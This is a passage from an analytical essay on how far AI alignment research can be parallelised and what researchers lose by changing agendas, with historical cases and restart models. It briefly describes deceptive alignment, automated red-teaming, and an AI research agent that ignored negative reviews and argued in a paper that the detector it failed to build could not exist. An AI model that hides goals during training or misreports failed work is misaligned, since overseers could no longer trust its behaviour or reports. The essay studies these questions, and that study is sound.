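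The later projects had mixed results. In *Ten Years of Polymath*, Gil Kalai (2019) counted 15 more formal projects in the first decade. One tried to improve the fastest known method for finding large primes without relying on chance, and produced only a partial result. Another worked on the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about sequences of plus and minus ones, in 2010 and again in 2012 without solving it. Kalai reported that Terence Tao solved it in 2015 by combining observations from the project with new results in number theory. Those results did not exist in 2010, so more participants would probably not have helped unless they had found them themselves.

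The eighth Polymath project shows where a large group helps most. In May 2013 the mathematician Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes lie at most 70 million apart. Others then worked together to lower that number. In the participants' retrospective, *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), Tao describes five groups working like a production line, each passing its improvements to the next. Three months of intense work lowered the bound to 4,680. One participant, Andrew Sutherland, credited this partly to a clear numerical measure of progress and to sub-problems that were more or less independent.

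James Maynard, working alone on a related idea from several months earlier, then lowered the bound to 600. His method was simpler and didn't need the estimates that had been the hardest part of both Zhang's work and the project's. Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions independently. After Maynard joined, the group took about eight more months to reach 246. The group was very good at exploiting a new idea, but the next new idea came from individuals. Two of them reached it at about the same time, which suggests that losing either one would not have delayed it much.

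Even a problem chosen because it divides easily can contain a part that takes a long time. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) set out to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others. That makes about 22 million questions, and volunteers with automated provers settled them all between September 2024 and April 2025. Most took almost no effort. About two dozen needed their own delicate constructions, and the hardest took several months to prove and check. More volunteers would have settled the easy questions sooner, but the hardest would still have taken months.

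None of these projects tried to invent a framework, which is the kind of work Soares has in mind. In 2014 Kalai asked whether this method could develop a new theory or area of mathematics, and suggested slower, longer projects to do so. He had not reported such a project by April 2026, when *Polymath News and AI* (Kalai, 2026) described plans to combine the method with AI.

### Einstein and Grothendieck

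Soares's examples of serial work are Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations. One commenter objected that collaboration with mathematicians had "very greatly amplified" both men.

The objection is largely right about Einstein. In 1907 he had the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and in 1912 he began looking for the equations that govern gravity, but he lacked the mathematics. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a geometer in Zurich, pointed him to a calculus that Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had set out in 1901 without gravity in mind. Sauer (2013), in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, argues that Grossmann did more than find the literature, as Einstein later recalled. He worked out what kind of mathematical object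 the theory needed and showed Einstein the Riemann tensor, the expression for curvature on which the final equations rest. Their joint 1913 paper had every ingredient of the theory except the correct field equations.

Einstein's notebook from the winter of 1912–13 contains an expression close to the correct field equations of general relativity, which he discarded and returned to almost three years later, according to Galina Weinstein's *Genesis of general relativity* (2012). Straumann writes in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (2011) that Einstein came "within a hair's breadth" of the theory late in 1912, and that conceptual difficulties delayed its discovery by about three years.

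The work of those three years was therefore not strictly serial. Einstein had misjudged a candidate, and a few other people who understood the problem as well as he did might have caught the error sooner, but there were hardly any such people. The mathematician David Hilbert took up the problem after Einstein lectured on the theory in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, and in November he submitted his own version within days of Einstein's final paper. He was a strong newcomer who caught up in months, though he started from an almost complete framework. The years from 1907 to 1913, when Einstein was working out what the theory should look like, are better evidence for a minimum time, but too few people were attempting it to tell how long that minimum was.

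In 1949 Grothendieck's mentors in Nancy gave him 14 open problems outside algebraic geometry, and he solved them all alone within months. His later rebuilding of algebraic geometry involved many people. From 1960 he ran a seminar near Paris where students and colleagues worked out large parts of the new theory, and Jean Dieudonné, who had helped set the 14 problems, spent years writing its foundational treatise with him. Many able people could combine their efforts on his programme because he had a framework that they accepted and could divide into parts, whereas Soares's five researchers share no such framework.

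Even with that help, the work took a long time. One of its main aims was to prove the Weil conjectures, which link the number of solutions of certain equations to the geometry of the shapes they define. André Weil stated them in 1949, when Pierre Deligne was a small child. Deligne, who became Grothendieck's student, proved the last of them in 1973. Those 24 years almost match Soares's guess of 25, and they fit his idea that a new framework may have to wait for people who grow up with it. One case can't rule out a faster route. Grothendieck had left his institute in 1970, and Deligne's proof did not follow his planned route. The programme continued after he left because the seminar had trained people who could take the next step and had written down most of what they needed.

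## Which kinds of alignment work must be done in sequence

Soares's rule of thumb is that the closer a piece of work is to observing how current models behave, the more people can share it, because many can make observations at the same time. Work has to be done in sequence to the extent that it needs a good theoretical framework. He did not claim that all alignment work resembles the invention of general relativity.

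Soares's clearest example of work that many people could do in parallel was "AI psychologizing". If researchers had AI systems that people could understand and good tools for looking inside them, many observers could study how such a system thinks. He could imagine this taking up most of the researcher-years in alignment, though he doubted that the field would get that far. His clearest example of serial work was developing a theory of minds and optimisation, or searching for the right concepts to describe them. He placed much current research in between.

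He gave several reasons why theory goes slowly, without separating them, and they have different implications for someone thinking of changing agenda.

One reason some alignment work must be done in sequence is that an idea can depend on an earlier one. For example, nobody can prove that an AI will let people switch it off until somebody has defined what that means. Different people can do the two steps, since anyone who can read the definition can attempt the proof.

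Another reason some work must be done in sequence is that one person may have to hold the whole problem in mind. Soares's researcher in a "mountain lair" rebuilds a set of concepts until they fit together. Ten people who each held a tenth of the concepts might never notice that two concepts conflict. Changing agendas loses the most work in this case, because much of the unfinished work exists only in the researcher's head.

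The last is that a field may have to outgrow its first framing, which happens slowly as one generation of researchers replaces another. Soares's figure of 25 years is based on this turnover. It gives established researchers little reason to stay with their current agenda, because on his account people who have spent twenty years inside a framework are unlikely to replace it, and a newcomer from another agenda might have a better chance.

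### Four questions to ask of any project

Four questions help to sort actual projects:

1. Does step two need the result of step one?
2. Can anyone score progress before the framework exists?
3. Can a newcomer take over within months?
4. Does an experiment or a real-world effect take a fixed time?

The first question is about whether each step depends on the one before it. The second matters because a reliable score lets many people try variations and keep the best, whereas without one an expert has to judge every attempt. The third is the most relevant to changes of agenda, because it identifies which projects can continue after someone leaves. The fourth identifies delays that more thinking can't shorten.

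*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) uses a similar list to forecast which alignment tasks AI will take over. The criteria are how easily people can check the output, how well they have specified the task, how quick the feedback is, how much training data exists and how many fields the task combines. Running an experiment to a clear specification does well on most of these, and deciding what a field should work on does badly. What Africa calls formalization, turning a vague worry into a question precise enough to answer, falls in between. Researchers on three of the five agendas that Africa's team follows explicitly say that they have not found the right questions.

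That is close to Soares's view, and it comes from someone who was asking about automation, not defending a theory of serial time. But it is one team's impression, and Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalization thin.

### Agent foundations

Research on corrigibility shows how theoretical work can develop in sequence. A corrigible AI lets people correct it, modify it or shut it down. Soares and colleagues set out the idea in 2015, with conditions such as a requirement that the AI not stop people from pressing its off switch. In 2016, computer scientists at Berkeley modelled the off switch as a simple game between a robot and a person. In 2024, another group analysed a version of the game in which the two players have different information.

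*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on this work. Its proposed agent pursues five separate goals in strict order of priority, starting with deference to people and ending with the task. The paper proves that this agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of the 2024 game. For a setting with many rounds and agents that create further agents, it proves a weaker guarantee, that the probability of breaking a safety condition stays below a limit even if the agent has learned its goals with small errors and plans slightly imperfectly.

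Each step used something from an earlier one, so the answer to the first question is yes. The chain took ten years, but few people were working on it. If each of the four steps took a year of work, a determined group could have finished in four years.

Anyone with the training can check a proof, and many people or machines can search for proofs once the definitions are fixed. But there is no score for whether a definition captures what people would want from an AI they can correct. A reply under Soares's post similarly argued that people cannot settle by deduction whether a system is aligned, though proving theorems about more abstract questions may help them understand alignment.

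A capable mathematician could take over a published theorem within months, but a half-formed definition is much harder to hand over because its author may not yet be able to say what is wrong with the alternatives. This work doesn't have to wait for experiments, so its speed depends almost entirely on how fast somebody can think. That is one reason AIs that do research could matter so much to it.

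### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers first had to find out what to look for. Single neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one at a time gives a muddled picture. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic used tiny networks to study superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. In the autumn of 2023 two groups, one of them at Anthropic, published ways to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a short list of active "features". Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model in 2024. In March 2025 it published a way to link features into graphs that trace some of the steps between a prompt and the model's answer.

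These steps depended on one another, yet they took only about two and a half years, far less than Soares's 25-year chunks, even though the work was conceptual. The two groups of 2023 published within weeks of each other, so losing either one would probably have delayed the field only slightly. Soares could reply that these researchers were improving a method inside a framework that may itself be wrong.

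The work of applying the tools is much easier to divide among people. Anthropic publicly released its graph-tracing tools in May 2025, so outsiders could start using them without inventing anything. The company said it took a few hours of human effort to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, so a hundred people could study a hundred such prompts in an afternoon. However, the graphs gave Anthropic satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Adding people would help with more prompts of the kind that already work, but understanding the other three-quarters requires a better method.

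Africa divides the field in a similar way. Training a sparse autoencoder on a given layer is routine, while working out what one of its features represents is open-ended technical work. Defining a model's "persona" is formalization. A persona might be a stable pattern that the model tends to return to, a hidden factor behind many of its answers, or a cluster in its internal activity. Researchers who choose a bad definition could run thousands of well-executed experiments on the wrong object.

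Some steps also had to wait for other people's work. One of Soares's commenters, explaining why a safety-minded company might build more capable models, pointed out that the filters in a small network that reads handwritten digits mean nothing to a human observer, while those in a large image-recognition network are mostly readable. Researchers therefore needed somebody to build the larger network first. Under Soares's argument, the question is whether each advance in interpretability is worth the calendar time that the more capable model uses up.

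### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI on tasks they cannot check directly. In 2018, OpenAI researchers including Christiano proposed one method, debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In an interview that year, Christiano said nobody knew whether there is a level of judging skill above which honest arguments win, or whether people are above it.

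Experiments with human debaters then showed that a dishonest debater can make an argument so long and tangled that an honest opponent can't find the mistake in it. In June 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute published a new set of rules, prover-estimator debate, to deal with this. One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability of each. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions about how stable those probabilities are, an honest debater can win without needing far more computing power than its opponent.

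The theorists needed the experiments to discover the problem, and the new rules must now be tested too. The work alternates between theory and testing, but people can do much of the testing in parallel, since many judges can hear different debates on the same day.

Africa reports that debate research at Google DeepMind has moved slowly despite strong teams and access to automation, because many obstacles were hard to foresee. For example, the members of a jury made judgements that were too similar, and the team needed new benchmarks before it could measure improvement. A team often discovers the next obstacle only after removing the previous one, so a project can be sequential even when each fix is routine.

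Alignment researchers also study one of the assumptions behind Soares's argument. In 2018 Christiano was on the board of Ought, a non-profit that was testing how far people can break a hard task into pieces that can be solved without seeing the whole. He considered it an open question whether a team can deal with a problem that no member understands as a whole. If teams could invent concepts this way, no researcher would need to hold the whole framework in mind, and a researcher's departure would do less harm.

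### Evaluations and red-teaming

Behavioural evaluations test what a model does in set situations, and red-teamers deliberately try to make it misbehave. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates much of this work. An AI auditor talks to the model under test, playing the users and supplying simulated tools, and another AI scores the conversation. Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on each of 14 models, for a total of 1,554 pairings. No pairing depends on the result of another, so with enough computing power Anthropic could run them all at once. Since people write the scenarios in ordinary language, a newcomer can contribute on the first day.

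Extra staff and money help most with work like red-teaming. If the best red-teamer leaves, the field loses some skill and ingenuity, but the scenarios and scores remain.

Evaluation also involves conceptual work. Africa gives the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while hiding goals of its own. Somebody has to define this precisely enough to write a test for it and be confident that the test detects the right thing. Counting how often a model lies to a simulated user is easy, but that count doesn't show whether a model that never lies in the test is hiding something. Running more scenarios won't show this either if they all rest on the same mistaken definition.

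### Long-run studies of deployed models

Some effects of AI appear only after people have used it for a while. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Ten times as many participants would have made the estimates more precise, but the trial still could not have shown what happens after a year.

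Work that takes a lot of calendar time may depend little on any one researcher. A year-long study takes a year no matter who runs it, and the model it examines may be out of date by the time the results arrive. But one researcher can supervise several studies at once, and a colleague with the protocol and the data can take over halfway through. Cancelling the study or starting it too late does lose time.

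The table gives a rough judgement on each question for the work described above.

| Kind of work | Step two needs step one | Progress can be scored early | Newcomer can take over in months | Fixed waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Yes | Proofs yes, definitions no | Written results yes, unfinished ideas no | None |
| Interpretability, finding concepts | Yes, in short steps | Partly | Often | Sometimes, for new models |
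| Interpretability, applying tools | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Little |
| Scalable oversight | Often | Partly | Usually | Training runs and trials |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Rarely | Yes, once the test is defined | Yes | Little |
| Long-run studies | Within each study | Yes | Yes | Weeks to years |

### Whether alignment needs new theory

How much serial time matters depends on which rows of the table alignment needs, so someone could accept the whole table and still disagree with Soares on this point. One commenter noticed that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics or theoretical work, which they called "almost uniquely serial among human activities". Engineering work is much easier to divide among people, as the rapid technical progress of wartime shows.

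A reply defending the post said that its examples were chosen deliberately. Nobody yet knows how to align a very powerful AI even in principle, so alignment is far from a well-specified engineering problem. Once somebody has invented the framework, an enormous number of engineers could work on it in parallel.

Both sides of this exchange can cite the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people, tried several ways of producing fissile material in parallel, and had a bomb within about three years. But physicists had explained nuclear fission in early 1939, before the project began. The example shows that engineers can work very fast once they have the basic theory, but not whether alignment researchers already have the theory they need.

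In 2018, Christiano favoured working on how to align what he called prosaic AI, meaning powerful AI built by scaling up existing methods, without any fundamental surprise about the nature of intelligence. He said MIRI's researchers thought this project was very likely doomed and that the field should step back and study rational agency instead. He put the chance that hindsight would clearly favour his own view at 50 to 60 per cent, and MIRI's at 10 or 20 per cent. These were guesses made in conversation, and he supported MIRI continuing its work.

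In the same interview, Christiano started from the view that the order in which technologies arrive matters much more than reaching a given point sooner. He also thought that a year's lead in research now might shrink to eleven months after five years and eight months after ten, because other people would rediscover the same things. But if every step takes a fixed time and latecomers can't skip any, a year's lead stays a year. His figures, which he offered only as an illustration, therefore assume that a larger field can get through the steps faster and make up much of the lost time.

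Christiano expected early work to count for more if powerful AI arrived within about ten years, since few people would have prepared for it. Soares instead thought the early years were valuable because even a large field would be too late.

Soares made that point in an imagined conversation with a researcher who builds more capable AI. The researcher says that few calendar years may be left once AI is nearly powerful enough to be dangerous, but that there will be far more researcher-years, because the best minds and plenty of money will have arrived by then. Soares answers that this could work only if alignment needs little serial labour. He expected that last period to be a handful of years at most, which he thought was too short.

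In 2018 Christiano said the most important part of his own research was conceptual: finding out whether schemes such as debate were a good idea at all. He later said in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread, that he had left OpenAI largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical issues. But the conceptual questions he cared about were narrower than a general theory of agency, and he thought that philosophers, computer scientists and people running experiments on human judges could work on them in different ways.

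Christiano also did not think that success required a complete solution. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), a later podcast interview, he described a range of possible outcomes. At one end, researchers understand on paper how to train an AI to do what people want. Further along, they don't understand this but can "wing it" by testing systems in strange situations and fixing what fails. Even if winging it failed, he saw more than a one-in-three chance of a good outcome if people recognised the danger and held back.

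One of Soares's readers thought the argument about serial time was convincing if success requires a comprehensive theory, but perhaps not if a "craft" of alignment is good enough for the systems of the day. In the second case, researchers could use each aligned generation of AI to help align the next, as long as their methods stayed ahead of the systems' abilities.

Yudkowsky has written that he would accept a powerful AI that performs one decisive task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people. He thinks current methods would miss even that target, which is why he and Soares want new theory. He rejects the view that this is a dispute over standards, with theorists demanding certainty and engineers settling for less.

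MIRI's researchers and Christiano disagree partly about whether useful feedback will come in time. Christiano expected AI to change the world over a few years, during which people would see many systems go wrong and learn from them. He compared this to pressing a new button every day, where a mistake causes a bad day and only about the sixtieth button could end the world. MIRI's researchers feared that a system could behave well throughout training and then pursue something else in new circumstances, in which case a long run of successes would prove little.

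Learning by trial and error also takes serial time. Researchers can't study how a method fails on the next generation of models until that generation exists, so the longest chain of dependent steps is the succession of models, and the companies that build them set its pace. A researcher who changes agenda in this kind of work loses some skills and perhaps some months, but much of what was known about the old model was going out of date anyway.

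If alignment needs a new theory, the work in the first row of the table and parts of the second matters most. Few people do that work, and their unfinished ideas are hard to hand over, so if one of them changes agenda, the field could lose years of progress that nobody else can make up. Africa reports that several agendas still lack precise questions, which suggests that some conceptual work is necessary even if Christiano was right. This doesn't show that finding those questions takes a generation, and some may take much less, since only a few years passed between superposition and the tracing of circuits.

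## What a change of agenda costs, worked through

After three years on an agenda, a theorist knows which approaches fail and roughly why, but has written little of this down. They also have half-formed concepts that nobody else could use yet, colleagues who share their vocabulary, and tools such as code, datasets or worked examples. Changing agenda puts all of this at risk, and how much stays useful depends mainly on how far the researcher moves.

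General skills, such as proving theorems or designing clean experiments, carry over to almost any new agenda. Tools often carry over between similar agendas. A researcher who switches from one interpretability method to another can keep most of their software, but would find little use for it in agent foundations. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, a review of models of scientific communities, contrast computational modelling, where starting a new topic takes few resources, with brain-imaging research, where it may require expensive equipment or lengthy retraining. Alignment theory needs almost no equipment, so a theorist who changes agendas mostly loses understanding specific to the old one.

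Understanding is hard to write down. The topologist William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematical knowledge is held mainly in the minds of the people working on a topic, and that documents only support it. His own ideas sometimes grew enormously when he tried to put them in a form others could follow. He thought papers came closer to covering a whole subject in algebra than in geometry, where he worked. Alignment theory is probably more like geometry in this respect, because its researchers have no standard background to rely on.

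### When a line loses its people

As a young man, Thurston proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the subject and warning students off it because they thought he was about to finish it. He soon moved on himself, though he thought good questions remained. He blamed the departures on his papers, which recorded conclusions without the background needed to follow them, and on his own assumption that people wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject and have theorems of their own to prove. When he wrote the essay, he thought that few mathematicians still understood what had once been the state of the art, and that neighbouring subjects had advanced more slowly as a result.

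Thurston himself lost much less. His work on foliations had strengthened his intuition for hyperbolic geometry, which led him to a famous conjecture about the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces. This is his own recollection of events in which he was the main actor, but it shows why the loss to a researcher who changes agenda needs to be counted separately from the loss to the line of research they leave. Once the last person who understands a line has left it, even published theorems may not be enough to restart it quickly.

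A line of research is much more likely to continue if a few people work on it rather than one. Suppose each person leaves at random, after two years on average, and any one of them could carry on alone. A single researcher has a 14 per cent chance of still being there after four years. With two researchers, the chance that at least one remains is 25 per cent, and with five it is 52 per cent. Newcomers who learn the work before the others leave would raise these chances.

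### A model of restarting

A small model with invented numbers shows how quickly the time lost to restarts adds up. Each line of research needs K years of uninterrupted work. Pivots come at random, r times a year on average, however well the work is going. After each pivot, the researcher starts a new line from scratch. The question is how long it takes to finish any line.

Pal and Reuveni (2016), in *First Passage Under Restart*, solved this for any process that may have to begin again, such as a search party that bad weather sends back to base. The average time to finish is the average length of an attempt divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Here an attempt succeeds if no pivot arrives for K years, which has a chance of e^(−rK). It ends at a pivot or at completion, whichever comes first, so it lasts (1 − e^(−rK))/r years on average. Dividing the length by the chance gives

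average time to finish = (e^(rK) − 1)/r

If a line of research needs four years and the researcher changes agenda every two years on average, each attempt has a 13.5 per cent chance of success and lasts about 1.7 years. The researcher needs an average of 7.4 attempts, which take 12.8 years in total.

An average says little to somebody with a deadline, so suppose that D years remain, where D is more than K but less than 2K. There is time for one complete run but not for two. The researcher can succeed by working straight through the first K years, with a chance of e^(−rK). Otherwise they must pivot at some point in the first D − K years and then have K clear years. The chance of a pivot in any short stretch of that early period is r times its length, and the chance of K clear years after it is e^(−rK) again. Together, these stretches contribute r(D − K)e^(−rK). Simple addition is correct because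 at most one of these runs can be completed in the time available. The total is

chance of finishing in D years = e^(−rK)(1 + r(D − K))

The table applies both formulas to a four-year line, with six years left for the second.

| Pivots | Average time to finish | Chance of finishing within six years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 100% |
| One every four years | 6.9 years | 55% |
| One every two years | 12.8 years | 27% |
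| One a year | 53.6 years | 5.5% |

Doubling the rate from one pivot every two years to one a year more than quadruples the average time, because rK, the expected number of pivots during one full run, is in an exponent. Someone who pivots once a year on average but works on one-year projects finishes each in 1.7 years on average, so pivoting this often does only modest harm to a series of model evaluations, though it greatly delays a long line of theoretical work.

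Timing matters as much as frequency. With six years left, a researcher can change agenda once in the first two years and still have four years for the new one. After that, too little time remains for another four-year line of research. People who switch because the deadline looks close therefore tend to do so when restarting is most harmful, unless the new line is shorter than the old one.

The economists Carnehl and Schneider (2021) model a similar choice in *On Risk and Time Pressure*. An entrepreneur must solve a problem by a fixed date and can either pursue her first idea or look for an alternative. A new idea still has to be turned into a solution, so it is worth less the later it comes, and worth nothing at the deadline. If she is optimistic about her first idea and has plenty of time, her best plan is to start with it, search for alternatives if it fails, and return to it if the search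 fails too. She can return with little loss because, in their model, a sound first idea is equally likely to succeed in any week of work. A theorist partway through a long chain of reasoning cannot do this if the partly built concepts have faded in the meantime.

Carnehl and Schneider also point out that a pivot takes preparation. Adding three months of preparation to each restart raises the average from 12.8 years to about 14.4. Skills and concepts that carry over between lines have a larger effect in the opposite direction. If the researcher spends the first of the four years on ones that every line needs, and has to acquire them only once, the average falls from 12.8 years to 8.3.

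### Writing up the stages

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, told a parable about two watchmakers whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Whenever the telephone interrupts Tempus, his half-built watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts each, then joins ten of these into a larger one, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. Simon calculated that, with a 1 per cent chance of interruption each time either man adds a part, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. He counted only five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts at an assembly, though a finished one takes ten. Correcting this halves the figure to about 2,000, which does not weaken his point.

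A written result can work like one of Hora's sub-assemblies. Suppose the four-year line consists of four one-year stages, and the researcher writes up each stage well enough for it to survive a pivot. At one pivot every two years, each stage takes 1.3 years on average, and the whole line takes 5.2 years instead of 12.8. At one pivot a year, the whole line takes 6.9 years on average instead of 53.6.

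A write-up is useful only if the researcher returns to the line of work, a successor takes it up, or the next agenda needs the same result. It also has to contain enough for a reader to continue the work. Thurston's papers on foliations did not contain enough, although their theorems were correct and in print. For unfinished theory, the write-up probably has to record the failed definitions along with the successful ones.

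Writing takes time too. People who run long computations face the same problem, and *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (2018) compares the two usual ways of dealing with a failure: starting the task over, or saving its state along the way and resuming from the last save. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) proves that the best plan is to split a long job into equal chunks and save after each. If a save takes C and failures come every μ on average, one chunk with its save should last roughly

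√(2Cμ) + C

If a write-up takes three months and pivots come every two years, this comes to a year of research followed by three months of writing. Adding three months to each of the four stages raises the average from 5.2 years to 6.9, still little more than half of 12.8 years. A researcher who was certain never to pivot would lose a year to these write-ups, which helps explain why people who expect to stay on one agenda put off writing up their work.

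### Ten researchers and one piece of news

The harm to a field depends on whether its researchers pivot separately or together. Suppose ten people have six years left, and each works on a different line of research that takes four years and pivots once a year on average. Each has a 5.5 per cent chance of finishing. If they pivot for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one of them finishes is 43 per cent. If they all pivot in response to the same news, such as the release of a surprisingly capable model, they all start over together, and that chance falls to 5.5 per cent. If they pivot every two years on average, the chance is 96 per cent when they pivot separately and 27 per cent when they pivot together.

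The average number of finished lines is the same whether researchers move together or separately, about half a line at the yearly rate. But when everybody moves together, the field usually finishes nothing and occasionally finishes ten lines at once. A single researcher who ignored the news would finish in four years and remove the risk of the field finishing nothing, at least in a model where every line is sound.

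A result that seems to refute a line of research can have the same effect, because it can lead everyone to abandon that line. Wu and O'Connor give the standard example from medicine. A 1954 study by Palmer convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and they blamed ulcers on excess acid until Warren and Marshall overturned this view in 1983. Some historians now think researchers had mostly dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer's study. That would make his paper less important, but a good line of research would still have gone without workers for decades.

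Philosophers have simulated how such mistakes arise. In these models, each scientist tests the theory that looks most promising and shares the results. A run of misleading data can lead the whole group to drop the better theory, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) found that a group is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about each other's results, although it takes longer to agree. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) showed that this finding holds for only some values of the models' settings.

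*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) is a more recent simulation of copying. Agents that strongly favoured apparently successful theories ended up making much more similar predictions than agents that did not. The study's measure of variety had a median of 5.5 in the first group and 20.7 in the second. The variety of the theories' internal settings differed by only about 4 per cent between the groups, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure used.

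Keeping alignment researchers ignorant of each other's work would still be a mistake, because they would miss results that ought to change their minds. Wu and O'Connor prefer that funders protect some unpopular lines of research with long-term grants and compensate the people working on them for the risk to their careers. A community can explore several options without anyone switching between them, as long as some members stay on each. This also protects serial time, though their argument is about finding the best theory, not about how long a line of research takes.

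### Pivots made on evidence

So far the example has assumed that every line would succeed if finished. Suppose instead that only one line in four is sound, and that a year's work on a line shows whether it is. With six years left and four needed to finish a line, a researcher who stays with their first choice has a 25 per cent chance of success. A researcher who leaves any line that proves unsound after a year can start one at the beginning of the first, second or third year and still finish it, so they get three tries. The chance that at least one is sound is 1 − (3/4)³, or 58 per cent.

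A researcher who pivots at random once a year, in the same conditions, has a 1.4 per cent chance, because they need four uninterrupted years and must happen to spend them on a sound line. Either pivoting researcher might easily change agenda twice in the first two years, so the number of moves on a CV would not distinguish them.

A faster test helps more. A six-month test would let the researcher try five lines, with a 76 per cent chance of success. A two-year test allows two lines and gives 44 per cent, and a three-year test gives no advantage over staying with the first line. Accuracy matters less than one might expect. Suppose the one-year test wrongly condemns half of the sound lines but never approves an unsound one. A researcher who tests the first two lines and, if both fail, stays with the third because no time remains for a fourth still has a 43 per cent chance.

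Serial work makes quick tests hard to find. If the fatal flaw in a line of research is in its fourth step, and that step needs the result of the third, the researcher can't do the fourth step first. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt suggests a partial solution in his essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. He advises starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time about whether the project will fail, and using a stand-in for any component that is slow to build. A theorist could assume that the third step has succeeded and look for a counterexample to the fourth. Steinhardt also warns against relying on weak evidence. One failed experiment rules out only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea, and a feeling that the idea won't work is a reason to try to prove that it can't.

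Lack of quick progress is a particularly unreliable test of a line of research. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth argues that "selection effects favor people doing easy things", whether or not those are the right things to work on. If newcomers who choose hard problems have less to show at the end of their first grant, dropping whatever has not produced results by then favors easy lines over hard ones. A sound line that requires a long chain of steps could fail such a test every time.

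### When there is no clear test

Often no experiment or proof will settle whether a line of research is sound, and the researcher can judge it only by how much time has passed. The decision scientists Kevin McCardle, Ilia Tsetlin and Robert Winkler describe a model of this situation in INSEAD Knowledge's *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*. They found that the best time to give up depends on how quickly new projects turn up and how quickly the researcher usually finishes one. The project's chance of success hardly matters, provided it is below about 50 per cent. Somebody who finds new projects quickly can drop old ones sooner. Promising new agendas in alignment theory are rare, so this favours patience there.

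McCardle and colleagues also suggested setting an "alarm clock" so that a search ends on time. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) argues in response that a search that looks excessive from outside may be the best choice, because the searcher has already learned from the failures and adjusted their effort. The paper advises outsiders to be cautious about telling anyone to abandon a project, and notes that effort can decline gradually without ending. A theorist who spends one day a week on an old line makes slow progress, but may keep enough of it in mind to return to it without starting over.

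Pivoting on a timer has some mathematical support if lines of research vary widely in length. If four lines in five take two years, the fifth takes forty, and nobody can tell them apart at the start, a researcher who never pivots takes 9.6 years on average to finish one. Pivoting at random times, once every ten years on average, cuts this to 5.2 years, and dropping any line that is unfinished after two years cuts it to 2.5. Pal and Reuveni prove that occasional random restarts always reduce the average completion time when its standard deviation is larger than its mean, as it is here. They also prove that some fixed quitting time does at least as well as any random pattern of restarts.

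The four-year line differs because its length never varies, so a restart can only add time. If every promising line in alignment theory needs about as long as Soares's 25 years, changing agenda at a two-year alarm would guarantee failure. If some need two years and others forty, never changing agenda would be the worse mistake. The history of mathematics contains both kinds, so it does little to settle the question for alignment.

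Researchers can also stay too long with an agenda. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) presents two case studies of AI agents that ran whole research projects. Neither agent abandoned its approach despite repeated negative AI reviews of its work, although both could have started a fresh attempt with a copy that knew nothing of the failures. After its early attempts to build a detector failed, one agent argued in a paper that no such detector could exist. The set-up required a paper at the end, which may partly explain this. A person with the same reviews and time to spare might have turned to something else much earlier.

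### What the harm depends on

The number of pivots is therefore a poor measure of the harm. At one pivot a year, a researcher with six years left may have a 1.4 per cent or a 58 per cent chance, depending on whether evidence prompts the moves. Pivots do the most damage when people learn nothing about the line they leave, when everyone pivots at once, and when nobody writes up what they had found. Urgency tends to produce all three conditions together. A startling model release is evidence about the deadline, but usually not about whether a given theory is sound. News of it reaches the whole field in a day, and people in a hurry rarely stop for three months to write.

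Such news can still be a good reason to move. A model in which every line takes four years and every finished line is equally useful cannot represent a researcher who learns that the deadline is three years away and switches to work that takes two. It also assigns no value to partial results, although a half-finished theory may help somebody else, and it assumes that people work at the same speed on their sixth line as on their first. Experienced researchers may pick up a new line faster, and some may work better after leaving a stale agenda, while others may never recover the concentration they had.

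Real pivots are also probably more clustered than the model's random ones, because they tend to follow surprising news or the loss of a grant. Clustered pivots do less harm than the formula suggests if the periods between clusters are long enough to finish a line of research. K is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows for certain how long a line takes until somebody finishes it, and lines abandoned early provide no figure.

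## What studies of scientists who change topic have found

The restart model shows how changing agendas could set a researcher back years, but its numbers are invented. Alignment has too few researchers to measure this loss very precisely. Larger sciences have publication records covering millions of careers, which researchers have used to compare scientists who change topic with those who don't.

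### The pivot penalty

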